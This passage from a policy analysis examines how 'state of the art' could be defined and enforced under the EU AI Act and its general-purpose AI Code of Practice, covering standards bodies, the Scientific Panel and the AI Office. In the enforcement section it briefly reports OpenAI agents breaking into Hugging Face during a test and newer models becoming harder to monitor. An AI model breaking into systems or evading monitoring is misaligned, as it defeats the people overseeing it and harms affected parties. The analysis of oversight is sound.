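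The process is also slow. The Commission adopted its request in May 2023 and asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The committee missed that date, and by May 2025 it expected to finish most of them shortly after August 2026, more than three years after the request. Even then, they would cover only part of the required subject matter. These standards all concern high-risk systems. The Commission can request others later, but a standard for general-purpose models would presumably take years too.

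Because drafts need consensus, a working group may also leave out material that proves too controversial. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) adds that European standards typically avoid hard normative questions. One such question is how many attacks in 100 a filter may let through, so a standard might explain how to measure that rate and leave someone else to decide what rate is acceptable.

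Another problem is circularity. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) asks whether standards are supposed to follow the state of the art or determine it. The Commission did not settle this in its draft request to the standards bodies, but it did say that the state of the art need not include research "still in an experimental stage". That definition is close to the one used for medical devices and much less demanding than the Code's. If the Commission used it in a request for standards on general-purpose models, firms could gain the presumption of conformity by meeting a lower standard than the Code's signatories accepted.

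| Route | Who judges | What they judge | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's process | AI Office, with help from the Scientific Panel | Availability, proportionality and verifiability | Untried | Needs expert staff and shared tests |
| TeleTrusT guideline | Association members | Recognition and proof in practice | New editions every few years | Rewards age as well as quality |
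| Expert survey | Whoever the researchers invite | Opinion on kinds of measure | Months | Too general for a single dispute |
| Harmonised standard | National experts, then national bodies | Whatever they can agree on | Three years or more | Leaves out contested questions |

In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit thought it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. If the companies write the standards, the standards will be much like the Code's best practice.

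### What the EU had set up by late 2026

The EU has most of the parts of the memo's process, but nobody has put them together. Providers and regulators meet regularly in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that at the third meeting, members considered combining companies' forecasts of future capabilities into a single industry view, and research organisations presented their own approaches. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth, in July 2026, the Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement providers' pre-release tests.

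These meetings can settle many practical questions quickly, but they are a poor place to decide what the state of the art is, because the members are the firms that the standard binds. A combined industry forecast has the same problem. If all the companies expect dangerous capabilities later than independent researchers do, averaging the companies' estimates hides that disagreement. The Future Society notes that the Taskforce communicates the state of the art to providers, whereas a register would also inform everyone else.

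The Scientific Panel is more independent. It has 60 members, and according to the European Commission its tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to evaluate models. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one, and that their declarations of interest are public. At least four-fifths of members should be nationals of EU countries or of associated ones such as Norway. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the chair and the secretariat appoint a rapporteur for each task, considering expertise and possible conflicts of interest. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide that secretariat, so the Panel is less clearly independent of the regulator than of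 companies.

The Panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and its experts may take part in evaluating models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). An alert lets the Commission demand information from the provider. Neither power lets the Panel rule on what the state of the art is. But because its tasks include evaluation methods, the Panel could still advise the Office that a particular test is out of date, and a provider would find that advice hard to dismiss.

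The European Commission has also begun to publish material on interpreting the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which it published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practices in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into a checklist. Commitment 8 has no state-of-the-art requirement, but providers must describe these responsibilities in their safety frameworks, which do have to be state of the art. The comparison with other industries is perhaps the most useful precedent, because it brings in evidence that AI companies do not control. Similar work on Measure 3.2, which covers model evaluations, would be even more valuable.

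For verifiability, the Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The text of the Code can change too. The first of its regular reviews is due by the summer of 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories will be invited to sign any updated version, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. The Office can also issue guidance on the Code's concepts without asking for new signatures, so guidance is the faster way to define the state of the art. A provider that strongly disliked the guidance could leave the Code. The Commission would then expect it to explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that providers outside the Code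 may face more requests for information.

### Enforcement so far

According to Verdict, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it had tools for complaints and whistleblowers and the support of the Scientific Panel and a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. Its safety unit had only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Code's chairs had backed a call for 100.

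According to the same reporting, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the best-documented safeguard failure of 2026 may fall partly outside the Office's powers.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answers should let officials compare how two leading developers repaired a similar weakness, which is better evidence than their published frameworks. But two companies' repairs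 only show what providers do, and officials would need outside researchers to say whether a stronger barrier was possible.

An open letter to EU leaders, which The Future Society helped organise, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Without that capacity, the verifiability criterion would require little more than better documentation from providers.

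As far as public reporting shows, by 24 November 2026 neither the Commission nor any court had issued a decision interpreting "state of the art" in Article 55 or in the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, but they did not explain the phrase in doing so. Several measures in the Code's safety chapter call for methods that are at least state of the art without naming them. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that following the chapter is enough because the Commission describes it as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices".

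For the same reason, the first real dispute is more likely to be about a test than a filter. Unlike the data-breach victim in C-340/21, the Office would presumably have to prove its case by showing that a better method existed and that the provider could have used it. This would be fairly easy if the provider had ignored a published, reproduced and affordable test, so the Office has good reason to wait for such a case before bringing its first.
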